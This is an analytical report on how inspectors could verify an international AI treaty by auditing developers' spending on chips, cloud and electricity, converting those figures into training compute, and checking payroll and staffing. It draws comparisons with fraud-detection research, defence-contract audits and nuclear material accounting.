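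In an AI case, the search might start with expense claims. A developer declares one site, but its head of research claims expenses every week for travel to a town where the developer has no office. The local company register shows a start-up there, run by a former colleague of the head of research. The developer owns the start-up's building and charges no rent, and the start-up runs its experiments on the developer's cloud account. No money passes between the two companies, so a search of bank payments would miss the connection. Free use of premises is on the PCAOB's list of warning signs, and free computing belongs on the same list.

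Other signs on the list would cause constant false alarms in this industry. They include sellers who fund their own customers, and "round-trip" deals in which each side pays the other a similar amount. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, for example, would trigger the first. An inspector would probably learn more from rent-free premises or a middleman with no obvious business purpose, because honest developers have less reason for either.

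### Comparing a total with an estimate

An auditor can estimate what a total should be and compare the estimate with what the company recorded, which is faster than checking thousands of payments one by one. Accountants call this a substantive analytical procedure, and the PCAOB's standard for it is AS 2305. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* quotes an explanation in which auditors first ask whether they can form a precise enough expectation, then what size of difference would be worth investigating. If they can answer both questions, they compare the figures and look into any difference above the threshold.

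Suppose a data centre ran 10,000 accelerators in April and used 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. In September the developer declares that only 5,000 are running, but the utility's meter shows 8 gigawatt-hours. If electricity use is proportional to the number of accelerators, the inspector would expect about 8,000 to be running. Weather and workload also affect electricity use, so the inspector allows for an error of 1,000 accelerators. The gap is 3,000, well over that allowance. The developer may reply that idle machines and cooling still use power, but the inspector would need evidence of that from someone other than the developer.

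The estimate is only useful if it does not depend on the figure it is meant to test. PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024) summarises a new version of AS 2305, proposed in June 2024, that would forbid auditors from basing their expectation on the company's own amount, a mistake known as "circular auditing". The electricity example could be circular in a less obvious way. If the inspector has only the developer's word that 10,000 accelerators were running in April, a false number for April would distort the estimate for September. The supplier's delivery records would be a better source.

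The proposal would also limit the threshold to what auditors call tolerable misstatement, roughly the largest error they will accept in an account. The accounting firm EY (2024) objected that this was too restrictive when auditors run other tests alongside the estimate. An inspector would worry that the limit was too loose, because amounts an auditor could ignore may matter a great deal under a treaty. One per cent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending for the first nine months of 2026 is about $188 million, enough to buy about 6,000 H100s at 2025 prices, while the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 16. So an inspector would do better to set the threshold as a number of accelerators per site or contract than as a percentage of total spending.

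### Revenue, staff and floor space

Research on accounting fraud gives some idea of how well such comparisons work. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, asked whether companies that invent revenue also report the physical growth that real revenue would need. A retailer that doubles its sales, for example, will normally have added shops or staff.

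The fraud sample consisted of companies that the SEC had charged with overstating revenue in at least one annual report. The researchers left out frauds that involved only quarterly figures, and companies whose original or corrected accounts they could not get. Students on auditing courses at three universities then picked a competitor without a fraud charge for each company and collected physical measures, such as the number of shops or the amount of warehouse space. For each pair, the researchers compared growth in revenue with growth in the physical measure, from the year before the fraud to the first year of the fraud.

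*Failing The Sniff Test*, a press release from Brazel's university, NC State, reports results on staff numbers for 110 fraudulent companies, from between 1994 and 2002, and 110 others. Revenue growth and employee growth differed by about 20% in the fraudulent companies and about 4% in the others. The comparison for other physical measures used 50 companies of each kind. The gap between financial and physical growth still helped distinguish the two groups after Brazel and colleagues allowed for other known signs of fraud.

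The study is encouraging for AI inspectors, but it tested for overstated revenue, where a company claims more activity than its buildings and staff can support. A developer with a hidden project would claim less activity than it carries out, so an inspector would look for staff, floor space or electricity growing faster than the declared work. The same logic ought to apply, but the study provides no evidence for this case.

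The sample also makes the measure look better than it would be in practice. It includes only frauds that the SEC found, and half of its companies were fraudulent, whereas an inspector would mostly see honest ones. Even with averages of 20% and 4%, many honest companies could have large gaps. AI developers would be among them, since Anthropic's revenue has grown by more than 1,000% in a year and its staff is very unlikely to have grown as fast.

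The companies also reported their own physical measures, in the same annual filings as their revenue. They could have altered these measures to match the manipulated revenue but mostly did not. Brazel told the Journal of Accountancy that people who manipulate revenue "don't cover their tracks with the nonfinancial measures." A developer that knew inspectors would compare its staff and floor space with its declaration would have a strong reason to make those figures match.

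*Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk*, a later study by Brazel and Jones, tested a wider range of comparisons over about 20 years. It found that the best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* puts that difference at 17.2% for fraudulent companies and 4.8% for the rest. Comparing revenue with staff numbers still helped, but the reported difference was only 3.7%. Auditors rely most on the company's own figures from the previous year and relationships within its own accounts, which were the least useful benchmarks. Only 40% of the auditors surveyed used industry data at the planning stage, when they decide where to look for problems.

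This is another reason to use estimates from outside the developer. An inspector could compare one developer's electricity use per declared accelerator with its competitors'. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and the comparison would fail if several of them were hiding research at once.

### How frauds come to light

Most frauds do not come to light through the accounts. In ACFE's latest cases, which its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, a tip was the first sign in 43%, internal audit in 15% and management review in 13%. Document examination and account reconciliation each uncovered 5%, and external auditors no more than 3%. The employer's own staff supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

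These figures don't apply directly to AI research. ACFE studies people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense, so the employer is the victim and wants to catch them, whereas in a hidden research project the employer would be the offender. Its internal auditors and managers, who together found 28% of ACFE's cases, would be working for the company under inspection, and some might be helping to hide the project. The external auditor is the closest equivalent to an inspector, but has one of the poorest detection records on the list.

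Frauds by owners and executives in ACFE's data also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months before anyone found them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Restricted research at a large developer would need money, computing and staff, so senior managers would almost certainly know about it.

However, inspectors could do better than external auditors. An ordinary audit checks once a year for errors large enough to matter to investors, while an inspector would look for one kind of activity and could concentrate on a fairly short list of chip sellers and cloud companies. ACFE's percentages also cover only frauds that somebody found, and they partly reflect how often organisations use each method. Frauds found by account reconciliation had been running for a median of 8 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and 18 for those found by external audits. That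 suggests monthly reconciliation could be worth doing even if it is rarely the first method to detect a fraud.

It would be unwise to rely on financial records alone to expose a violation. They are likely to be more useful once someone has told inspectors where to look. If a vendor's employee reports that 300 servers went to an unlisted warehouse, inspectors have a supplier to write to, a delivery date and an address, which are much easier to check than a developer's entire spending for the year.

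## How are bills for chips, cloud and electricity converted into amounts of computing?

An inspector can estimate a developer's accelerator-hours from the money it paid, the number of accelerators it had, or the electricity they used. Multiplying the hours by the speed of the chips gives FLOP, the unit in which laws and draft treaties usually set limits on training. The inputs are uncertain, and for a developer with 100,000 accelerators, a 1% error in a year's total exceeds most of those limits.

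### From money to hours

The formula for money is:

*accelerator-hours = (bill − charges for other things) ÷ price per accelerator-hour*

The "other things" include ordinary processors, memory and storage, whose prices move separately. The cloud company Nebius raised its pay-as-you-go rates for some Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October 2026, and its memory prices by about 41%, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. A customer's bill could therefore have risen that month even if the customer used no more accelerators.

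The price per hour is harder to determine, because an H100 had several prices that month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction index of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Nebius charged $4.50 on demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices; Peers IREN, CRWV Jump*. Its competitor CoreWeave charged $6.16. Spheron (2026), a smaller cloud company with an interest in making CoreWeave look expensive, calculates that a 60% discount for reserved capacity would cut CoreWeave's price to about $2.46. Customers who signed earlier may pay even less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

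The table shows how many H100-hours a $10 million bill would represent at each price.

| Price basis | Price per H100-hour | Hours for $10m |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave on demand (Spheron) | $6.16 | 1.6 million |
| Nebius on demand (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | 2.2 million |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | 2.8 million |
| Transaction index (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | 3.6 million |
| CoreWeave with a 60% discount (Spheron) | $2.46 | 4.1 million |
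| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | 4.3 million |
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | 5.9 million |

An inspector with only a bank statement could not tell whether $10 million a month paid for 2,300 H100s or 8,200. The contract would resolve most of that uncertainty, but outsiders can't look up the discount. According to Spheron, CoreWeave does not publish the discount for each length of commitment.

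Without the contract, an inspector would have to estimate prices from a market index. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines hourly prices from large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. Such an index is a fair guide to what a typical customer pays, but less so for a large developer.

The conversion also depends on the date of the price used. The trading platform Ornn put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An inspector who converted a September bill at the August price would overestimate the hours bought by 22%.

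Even reports of the same price data can differ. In October, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn's figures for 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%. Asianet Newsable also mentions a second measure, in which rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. The smallest and largest rises in iXBT's article are also 9% and 143%, so iXBT may have mistaken that measure for the price change.

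Bills within an organisation are the least reliable to convert. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report from SMM, found a university charging 1.2 yuan an hour for a graphics card that a commercial platform rented out at 1.92 yuan. SMM warns against comparing the two prices because the university's reflects subsidies and different costs. A developer that owns its data centres can set any internal price it likes. If that price is below the market price, an inspector who divides the bill by the market price will undercount the hours.

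### From chips to hours

The second formula needs no prices:

*accelerator-hours = number of accelerators × hours in the period × availability*

Availability is the share of time that the accelerators are in working order. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators provides 876 million accelerator-hours in a year of 8,760 hours if none of them breaks, and 832 million at 95% availability. When new accelerators arrive during the year, the inspector calculates the accelerator-hours for each period between arrivals and adds the results.

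The chip count is usually the most certain input, because it can come from the supplier's delivery records and a visit to the site. Availability is less certain. Machines in large clusters fail constantly, but engineers quickly swap in spares, so failures may reduce the available hours by only a few per cent. Rental contracts often promise a minimum availability, and the landlord or cloud company will have records of whether it met that minimum, since customers can claim money back if it didn't.

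The two routes can give very different results, as they do for Anthropic. Under the terms SpaceX published in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month. At the October transaction price of $2.74, that would buy 456 million H100-hours, or about 634,000 H100s running all month. Colossus 1 in Memphis has only 220,000 chips. This gap can arise without any concealment, because the contract also covers capacity at a second site, newer chips cost more per hour than H100s, and the October market price was not the price the two companies agreed in spring.

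### From electricity to hours

Electricity gives a third estimate:

*accelerator-hours = metered kilowatt-hours ÷ kilowatts per accelerator under load*

The kilowatts per accelerator have to cover the chip, its share of the server and network equipment, cooling, and losses in the power supply. Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts for its 220,000 chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. This figure is rough because a site's capacity is higher than its average consumption. At that rate, the 401 megawatts that Anthropic has leased in Kentucky would have room for about 290,000 accelerators of the same kind. Newer chips generally draw more power, and at 2 kilowatts each the site would hold about 200,000.

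Engineers measure the overhead for cooling and power losses by dividing the energy that enters the building by the energy that reaches the computers. Suppose this ratio is 1.1 in winter and 1.3 in summer. The same computing would then need 18% more electricity in summer, and an inspector who ignored the weather would mistake the increase for extra accelerators.

Ignoring the power that idle machines use causes a larger error. In the earlier electricity example, the September meter reading implied that 8,000 of the 10,000 accelerators were busy, while the developer declared 5,000. The estimate of 8,000 assumes the other machines were off. If they were on and drew 40% as much power as busy ones, the same bill would mean about 6,700 busy accelerators. If they drew 60%, it would mean exactly 5,000, as declared.

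The inspector could measure how much power the machines draw when idle by asking the operator to run no work on them for an hour while someone reads the meter. Without this test, the developer can account for much of its electricity use by claiming that idle machines draw a lot of power.

Wasil and colleagues think that energy readings could give a reasonable approximation of a site's FLOP, but that coarse readings may catch only large violations. They also point out that a violator could put a data centre inside a power plant, where its energy use would be hard to separate from the plant's own.

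The three formulas measure slightly different things, so an inspector can learn from comparing them. Spending shows the hours the developer paid for, including any it never used. The chip count shows the hours it could have used, and electricity comes closest to showing the hours it did use. For an honest developer with a long contract, the spending estimate would normally be the highest and the electricity estimate the lowest. If the electricity estimate is well above the hours the developer paid for, either the power figure is wrong or the building contains accelerators that are missing from the bills.

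### From hours to FLOP

To get from accelerator-hours to FLOP, the inspector needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it reaches on average:

*FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation*

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The European Commission (2025) sets out the same calculation in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. In one example, a developer used 370,000 H100-hours to train a language model with a billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, which gives a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On those assumptions, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

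Utilisation is usually the weakest part of the estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of peak speed, so an H100-hour could yield anything from 0.7 × 10^18 to 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Common monitoring software also reports "utilisation", but there it means the share of time a chip was doing anything at all. A chip can show 95% on that measure while working at 40% of its peak speed, and an inspector who used the 95% in the formula would overestimate the amount of computing by more than a factor of two.

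Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get about twice as many FLOP from the same hours as one that uses 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Bills don't show which format the developer used, so the inspector has to ask.

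For a training run that the developer has declared, there is a check that does not involve hardware at all. For many large language models, the Commission allows this approximation:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that the model reads. About two of these process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the model. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 operations (FLOP). If the chips could have performed ten times as many operations in the hours the developer assigned to that run, the inspector would want to know what else they were doing. A difference of up to a factor of two may just reflect errors in the two methods.

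### The error that European rules allow

These calculations already have legal consequences in the European Union. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may count as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

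The guidelines let providers choose their estimation method, but providers must document their assumptions and, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. The Commission says it allows this margin because computing is hard to estimate, particularly before training has finished. A provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.15 × 10^25, which would keep the estimate below the systemic-risk threshold and within the 30% margin.

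That tolerance is reasonable for sorting models into broad classes but would be far too loose for finding hidden work. The Commission's definition of training computing also leaves out much of what an inspector would look for. Providers count the computing that went into the model, including computing for private synthetic training data that they later threw away. They don't have to count testing, or exploratory research whose only contribution is what people learned from it. The Commission's example of such research is work "that result[s] in more efficient training techniques", which is close to what Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict. A developer could comply fully with the EU rules while reporting only a small part of the computing it paid for.

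### The balance

An inspector who wants to account for everything has to start from the developer's total capacity and subtract each use of it:

*residual = capacity obtained − declared training − declared experiments − serving customers − idle time − repair*

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a similar procedure "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. They suggest, among other checks, re-running some declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They concede that showing too few chip-hours are left over is "non-trivial" for most methods of checking.

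All figures in the following balance are invented. The developer has 100,000 accelerators for a year. The last column gives each line's standard error, the typical size of a mistake in measuring it.

| | Hours (millions) | Standard error | Standard error (million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity obtained | 876 | 1% | 8.8 |
| Declared training | 260 | 2% | 5.2 |
| Declared experiments | 180 | 5% | 9.0 |
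| Serving customers | 280 | 10% | 28.0 |
| Idle time | 70 | 20% | 14.0 |
| Repair | 40 | 20% | 8.0 |
| **Residual** | **46** | | **35** |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the residual is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 35 million hours or 4% of capacity. Serving customers contributes far more to it than any other line. If the inspector halved the error on that line, perhaps by checking customers' invoices at the cloud marketplaces, the standard error of the residual would fall to about 25 million hours. Halving the error on declared training would hardly change it.

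Idle time needs the most scrutiny, because a developer that measures training, experiments, serving and repair, then calls everything else "idle", will always have a residual of zero. The balance is a useful test only if the idle hours come from a separate record, such as the cloud company's logs or a meter. Repair poses a similar but smaller problem, because an inspector who has already reduced capacity for availability would count repair twice by subtracting it again.

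### How large a gap can pass?

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Plants that process plutonium never account for every gram, so inspectors have to decide when a shortfall, which they call "material unaccounted for", is too large to be measurement error.

Inspectors usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. If nothing is missing, the measured residual varies around zero with a standard error *s*. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at 1.645*s* goes off by mistake 5% of the time. A real loss has to be another 1.645*s* above that threshold to set off the alarm 95% of the time, so the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 3.3*s*.

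Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a calculation for a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that, with a measurement error of 1% and one stocktake a year, the smallest loss that could be reliably detected was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough to matter for a bomb. Lyman describes 246 kilograms as the amount above which inspectors could be 95% certain of a diversion. More precisely, it is the loss that would set off the alarm 95% of the time, with the alarm threshold at about 123 kilograms.

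The percentages are a matter of choice. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that an IAEA advisory group recommended the agency's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards. Lyman argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the public would accept more false alarms in return for better detection. The parties to an AI treaty could also accept more false alarms for better detection, though the share of alarms that are false would also depend on how rare violations are.

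In the balance above, the alarm line is 1.645 × 35 million, or about 58 million hours, so the residual of 46 million would not trigger an alarm. With the better figures for serving customers, the line would fall to about 42 million hours and the same residual would trigger one, even though the developer's behaviour had not changed.

In a simpler version of the example, with 876 million hours and *s* at 5%, a gap of less than about 145 million hours could go unnoticed. That is roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, which assumes a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. With *s* at 1%, the limit falls to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

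With the Commission's figures for the H100, these amounts rise to about 2.6 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^25. If utilisation varied from 20% to 60%, the first would be between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26. The next table compares both amounts with some legal limits and one well-known training run, using the Commission's figures and the October price of $2.74 an hour. Its last column gives the standard error an inspector would need to detect each amount reliably in a year's balance for 100,000 H100s.

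| Computation | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost | Standard error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that needs approval in the MIRI draft | 10^22 | 5,600 | $15,000 | 0.0002% |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 56,000 | $154,000 | 0.002% |
| Training that the MIRI draft bans | 10^24 | 560,000 | $1.5m | 0.02% |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 5.6 million | $15m | 0.2% |
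| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 | About 4 × 10^25 | 22 million | $62m | 0.8% |
| Gap that can pass with *s* at 5% | 2.6 × 10^26 | 144 million | $395m | 5% |

A developer with 100,000 accelerators and a balance accurate to 5% could hide six training runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To catch a single run at the MIRI draft's limit, the balance would have to be accurate to 0.02%, or about 20 accelerators out of 100,000. No combination of bills and meters is likely to get near that. A run of that size would cost about $1.5 million, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A single new research idea can take even less computing.

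If the inspector knows only market prices, the test is close to useless, because with a standard error of 30% the smallest gap it can detect is 99% of the developer's capacity. The EU's tolerance is not a standard error, but if 19 estimates in 20 fell within it, the standard error would be about 15%, and half of the cluster could be doing undeclared work without being detected.

Separate balances for each site would make smaller gaps detectable. A site with 1,000 accelerators offers 8.76 million accelerator-hours a year, so with *s* at 1% the detectable gap would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, below the MIRI draft's limit for banned training. But an inspector who checked 100 honest sites this way would expect about five false alarms each time. A developer could also spread the hidden work thinly across all the sites.

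Shorter periods have a similar effect. For one month of the 100,000-accelerator cluster, with *s* again at 1%, the detectable gap is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could stay below that amount every month, so the inspector would also add up the monthly residuals. Random errors partly cancel, so their total over a year is only about 3.5 times the error for one month. A mistake that repeats every month, such as a wrong figure for power per accelerator, adds up to 12 times its monthly size.

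### When a residual won't go away

These difficulties arose at a nuclear fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994. The plant's instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. According to Lyman, the operator refused to cut the equipment open until an advocacy group made the problem public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms.

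An AI developer's idle hours, like the plutonium powder left in the pipes at Tokaimura, are a plausible explanation that is hard to measure. The Tokaimura operator could eventually scrape out the plutonium and weigh it, but nobody can go back and measure an hour of computing from last March, so inspectors would have to agree on the meters and logs before the year began.

Lyman also describes a second plant at the same site, where the measured plutonium seemed to fall 206 kilograms short of what had arrived over the plant's lifetime. A few months after admitting this, Japan put the real shortfall at 59 kilograms and attributed the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman questions how Japan could be so precise about quantities so hard to measure. An inspector should be just as wary if a developer responds to an unexplained gap in its computing with a new estimate of how long its chips sat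 idle.

Nuclear material accounts have also detected a real loss. In 2005 a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were out of order, and the first sign of trouble came from the department that kept the material accounts, which took eight months to notice. The leak was an accident, though, so it doesn't show that accounts would catch someone deliberately keeping losses below the alarm threshold.

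### Errors that the three routes share

Combining several estimates helps inspectors most when the estimates' errors have different causes. If three independent estimates each have a standard error of 5%, their average has a standard error of about 2.9%. Averaging barely helps if most of each error comes from a common source. For example, a shared error of 4 percentage points and an independent error of 3 combine to give each estimate a standard error of 5%. The average of three such estimates still has a standard error of about 4.4%.

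Accelerator-hours can be estimated from spending, chip counts or electricity use, and the main uncertainties are, respectively, the price, the availability and the power per accelerator. But all three estimates are converted to FLOP using the same peak speed and utilisation. If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation and the developer achieves 60%, all three will agree closely but be a third too low. It is therefore better to reconcile the estimates in accelerator-hours and convert only the hours left unexplained.

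Estimates can also share errors because of how the inspector obtained the inputs. If the price per hour is the cloud company's bill divided by the hours in its log, the estimate based on spending will reproduce the log, so comparing them tests nothing. If one cloud company supplies the invoice, the hardware count and the electricity figure, three matching estimates still depend on a single source.

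A hidden site would escape both the chip count and the electricity estimate, because inspectors would check only the declared sites. Payments to its landlord or chip supplier might still show up in bank records. This is a reason to keep using payments as a check, even though they give the least precise estimate of computing hours.

### One bill, many possible jobs

Many patterns of work can add up to the same total on a bill. The 1.44 million unexplained hours in the first invented example could be 2,000 accelerators used for a whole month, or 20,000 used for three days. The smaller group might have been running hundreds of unrelated experiments, while the larger one might have been training a single model, which requires many accelerators to work together.

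A monthly electricity bill would be the same in both cases, but hourly meter readings would show a three-day surge if the 20,000 accelerators had otherwise been idle. Many utilities also charge large customers for their highest demand in the month, so even a monthly bill may hint at the peak. Hourly readings can also help identify the type of work, because demand from an AI company's customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a large training run is usually steadier.

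A developer that expected inspectors to look at the readings could hide the pattern by running low-priority work whenever the accelerators would otherwise be idle, so that the site drew nearly constant power all month. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably identify jobs from power consumption alone if a determined state tried to mislead them, but they think it might be feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

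An invoice for rented computing can show even less. An on-demand bill may list when each machine started and stopped, but not which jobs it ran, and a machine can run a thousand jobs in a week. To find how long a particular job ran, the inspector would need the job scheduler's log, which records which program ran on which accelerators and when. The developer often controls that log. An invoice for reserved capacity also covers idle hours, so it would not even show when the machines were on.

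## What can payroll and hiring show about research?

Payroll records can show an inspector that a person exists, how much they earn and who pays them, but not what work they did on a given day. A researcher who stops designing training methods and starts answering customers' emails may still get the same salary from the same employer.

The accounting firm PBMares points out that labour, unlike other costs that contractors charge to the US government, has no invoice, purchase order or receipt from a third party to support it. Banks and tax offices have records of wages, but not of the hours worked. A cloud company knows how many accelerator-hours it delivered to a developer, but no outsider counts the hours an employee spent on each project. Inspectors can ask employees, who know how they divided their time.

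### Matching people to payments

The table lists the records an inspector could compare with a developer's payroll.

| Record | Who else usually has it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tax withheld from wages | Tax office | The employer that reported the wages, and any second employer |
| Salary payments | Bank | The account that received the money |
| Badge and computer-account logs | Sometimes a landlord or software supplier | Whether the person came to work or logged on |
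| Visa filings | Immigration authority | Job title, workplace and often a description of the job |
| Equity grants | The firm that administers the share plan | People the developer pays in shares |

Tax authorities receive pay records sooner in some countries than in others. British employers report each employee's pay to the tax office on or before payday. American employers send the federal government quarterly totals and an annual form for each employee, so an inspector there might get the data faster from the employer's bank or from any outside firm that runs its payroll.

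Visa filings are unusual because they describe the work. An American employer that sponsors a foreign specialist must state the job title, wage and workplace, and usually explains the duties. If a developer declared that it had stopped all training research, it would need to explain a new petition for a specialist in training methods. However, the filing describes what the employer planned when it applied, and the job may have changed since.

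Equity matters because AI companies pay many researchers partly in shares. Someone who receives shares from a developer but no salary could be a former employee, an adviser, or a researcher whose wages come from another company.

### Ghosts and missing names

Ghost employees are usually a way to steal from an employer, but a developer could also use them to move money to a hidden project and record it as ordinary pay. An inspector can find them with an existence test, by looking for the person behind each name on the payroll.

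Suppose a developer's June payroll lists 812 people, and 20 of them never used a badge that month. Eleven worked from home and logged on every day, and three were on parental leave, which the tax office can confirm. The other six have never logged on, and their salaries go to accounts that forward the money to a single company. If each of these ghost employees is paid $400,000 a year after tax, that company receives $2.4 million a year, enough to rent about 100 H100s all year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour.

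Researchers who are missing from the payroll are a bigger worry. Finding them takes a completeness test, which starts with evidence of work and looks for matching evidence of pay. The inspector could take the list of accounts with access to the developer's training code and look for each person on the payroll. Suppose that of 650 accounts, 590 belong to employees, 40 to contractors with matching invoices, and 12 to university staff on a declared collaboration. The inspector would then ask who pays the people using the remaining eight.

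Some of a developer's workers may be missing from its payroll for innocent reasons. Companies often hire foreign staff through an "employer of record", a firm that legally employs people on another company's behalf. That firm has the payroll and tax records, and may send the developer one monthly invoice that doesn't name anyone. An inspector would need the firm's list of workers as well as the invoice.

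The search depends on a complete list of accounts, which the developer controls. A hidden team would probably use a separate code repository and computers. Other clues could come from outside, such as names on research papers, visitor badges at a rented building, or staff who are still paid but stopped coming to the office in the month a ban began.

A researcher could also secretly hold a second job. Scher notes that some companies already look for this by monitoring network activity and badge logs, and suggests adapting their methods. A tax office could spot a second wage more easily, but not if the other employer paid in cryptocurrency or promised a reward later. Staff who hold enough shares in a listed company such as Anthropic could also afford to work unpaid for years.

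### Unannounced visits to defence contractors

The US government already checks whether people are doing the work it pays for. Some defence contracts reimburse a contractor's costs, including wages, while others pay a fixed price. A contractor with both kinds can gain by billing hours spent on fixed-price work to a contract that reimburses them. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) therefore sends auditors to check who is working on what.

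DCAA's *CAM Chapter 06* (2025), part of the agency's audit manual, describes two ways to check how employees charge their time. In a floor check, auditors visit the work area to check that employees exist, are following the timekeeping rules, and are charging their time correctly at that moment. According to PBMares, these visits are unannounced. Interviews cover a longer recent period, and DCAA recommends them where it sees a high risk of false charges.

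Auditors check that employees are at work, are doing the job in their classification, and are charging their time to the right account. A company representative attends the auditors' interviews with employees, but may not coach them or interpret their answers. An employee who wanted to report something would still have to do it in front of the employer. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI researchers, in which the researchers' home state could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. A researcher working on a secret state project would be unlikely to speak freely in such an interview.

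DCAA stresses that auditors can do real-time checks only during the year in question, because memories fade and evidence becomes harder to find. If they miss the year, they can check whether the contract called for a scientist, for example, or ask the official in charge of the contract for other evidence. These substitutes show that a charge is plausible, but not that the scientist did the work. If auditors can't find adequate evidence, they may have to decline to give an opinion on labour costs. An inspector who arrived a year after a research ban began would have the same difficulty.

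The manual also lists conditions that should make auditors suspicious, including sudden growth in a labour account and projects about to exceed their budgets. It recommends looking at accounting entries that move costs after the fact, since many frauds involve falsified payroll records or records of how employees divided their time. At an AI developer, such an entry might move 30 researchers' wages from "model training" to "customer support" in the week a ban takes effect. The researchers could really have changed jobs, and a floor check would be a good way to find out.

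An inspector can easily miss a small team on a single visit. If ten of a developer's 800 staff are doing restricted research and the inspector picks 40 people at random, there is about a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten. Twelve monthly visits would raise that to more than 99%. The inspector would still have to detect any false answers that person gave. Many salaried researchers also keep no record of their hours by project, so the inspector would have nothing to compare their answers with unless the authority required timesheets.

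### What went wrong with one floor check

A floor check also depends on auditors following up what they find. In 2009 the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD IG) reviewed a check at a company it called Contractor C, where DCAA had concluded in September 2005 that timekeeping had no significant deficiencies. The auditors' papers contained evidence that salaried employees were working unpaid overtime and leaving some of it off their timesheets, but nobody pursued it. The DoD IG found that the work did not support the conclusion, and that someone had changed the draft findings without adequately documenting why.

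DCAA repeated the check and in April 2008 reported eight significant deficiencies, including the unrecorded overtime. By then, wage charges for four financial years were in doubt. When auditing the first of those years, auditors had tried to make up for the gap by reviewing accounting adjustments and comparing forecast staff numbers with actual ones. The DoD IG could not see how either method would reveal unrecorded hours. It wanted a thorough analysis of time charges that included interviews covering several pay periods.

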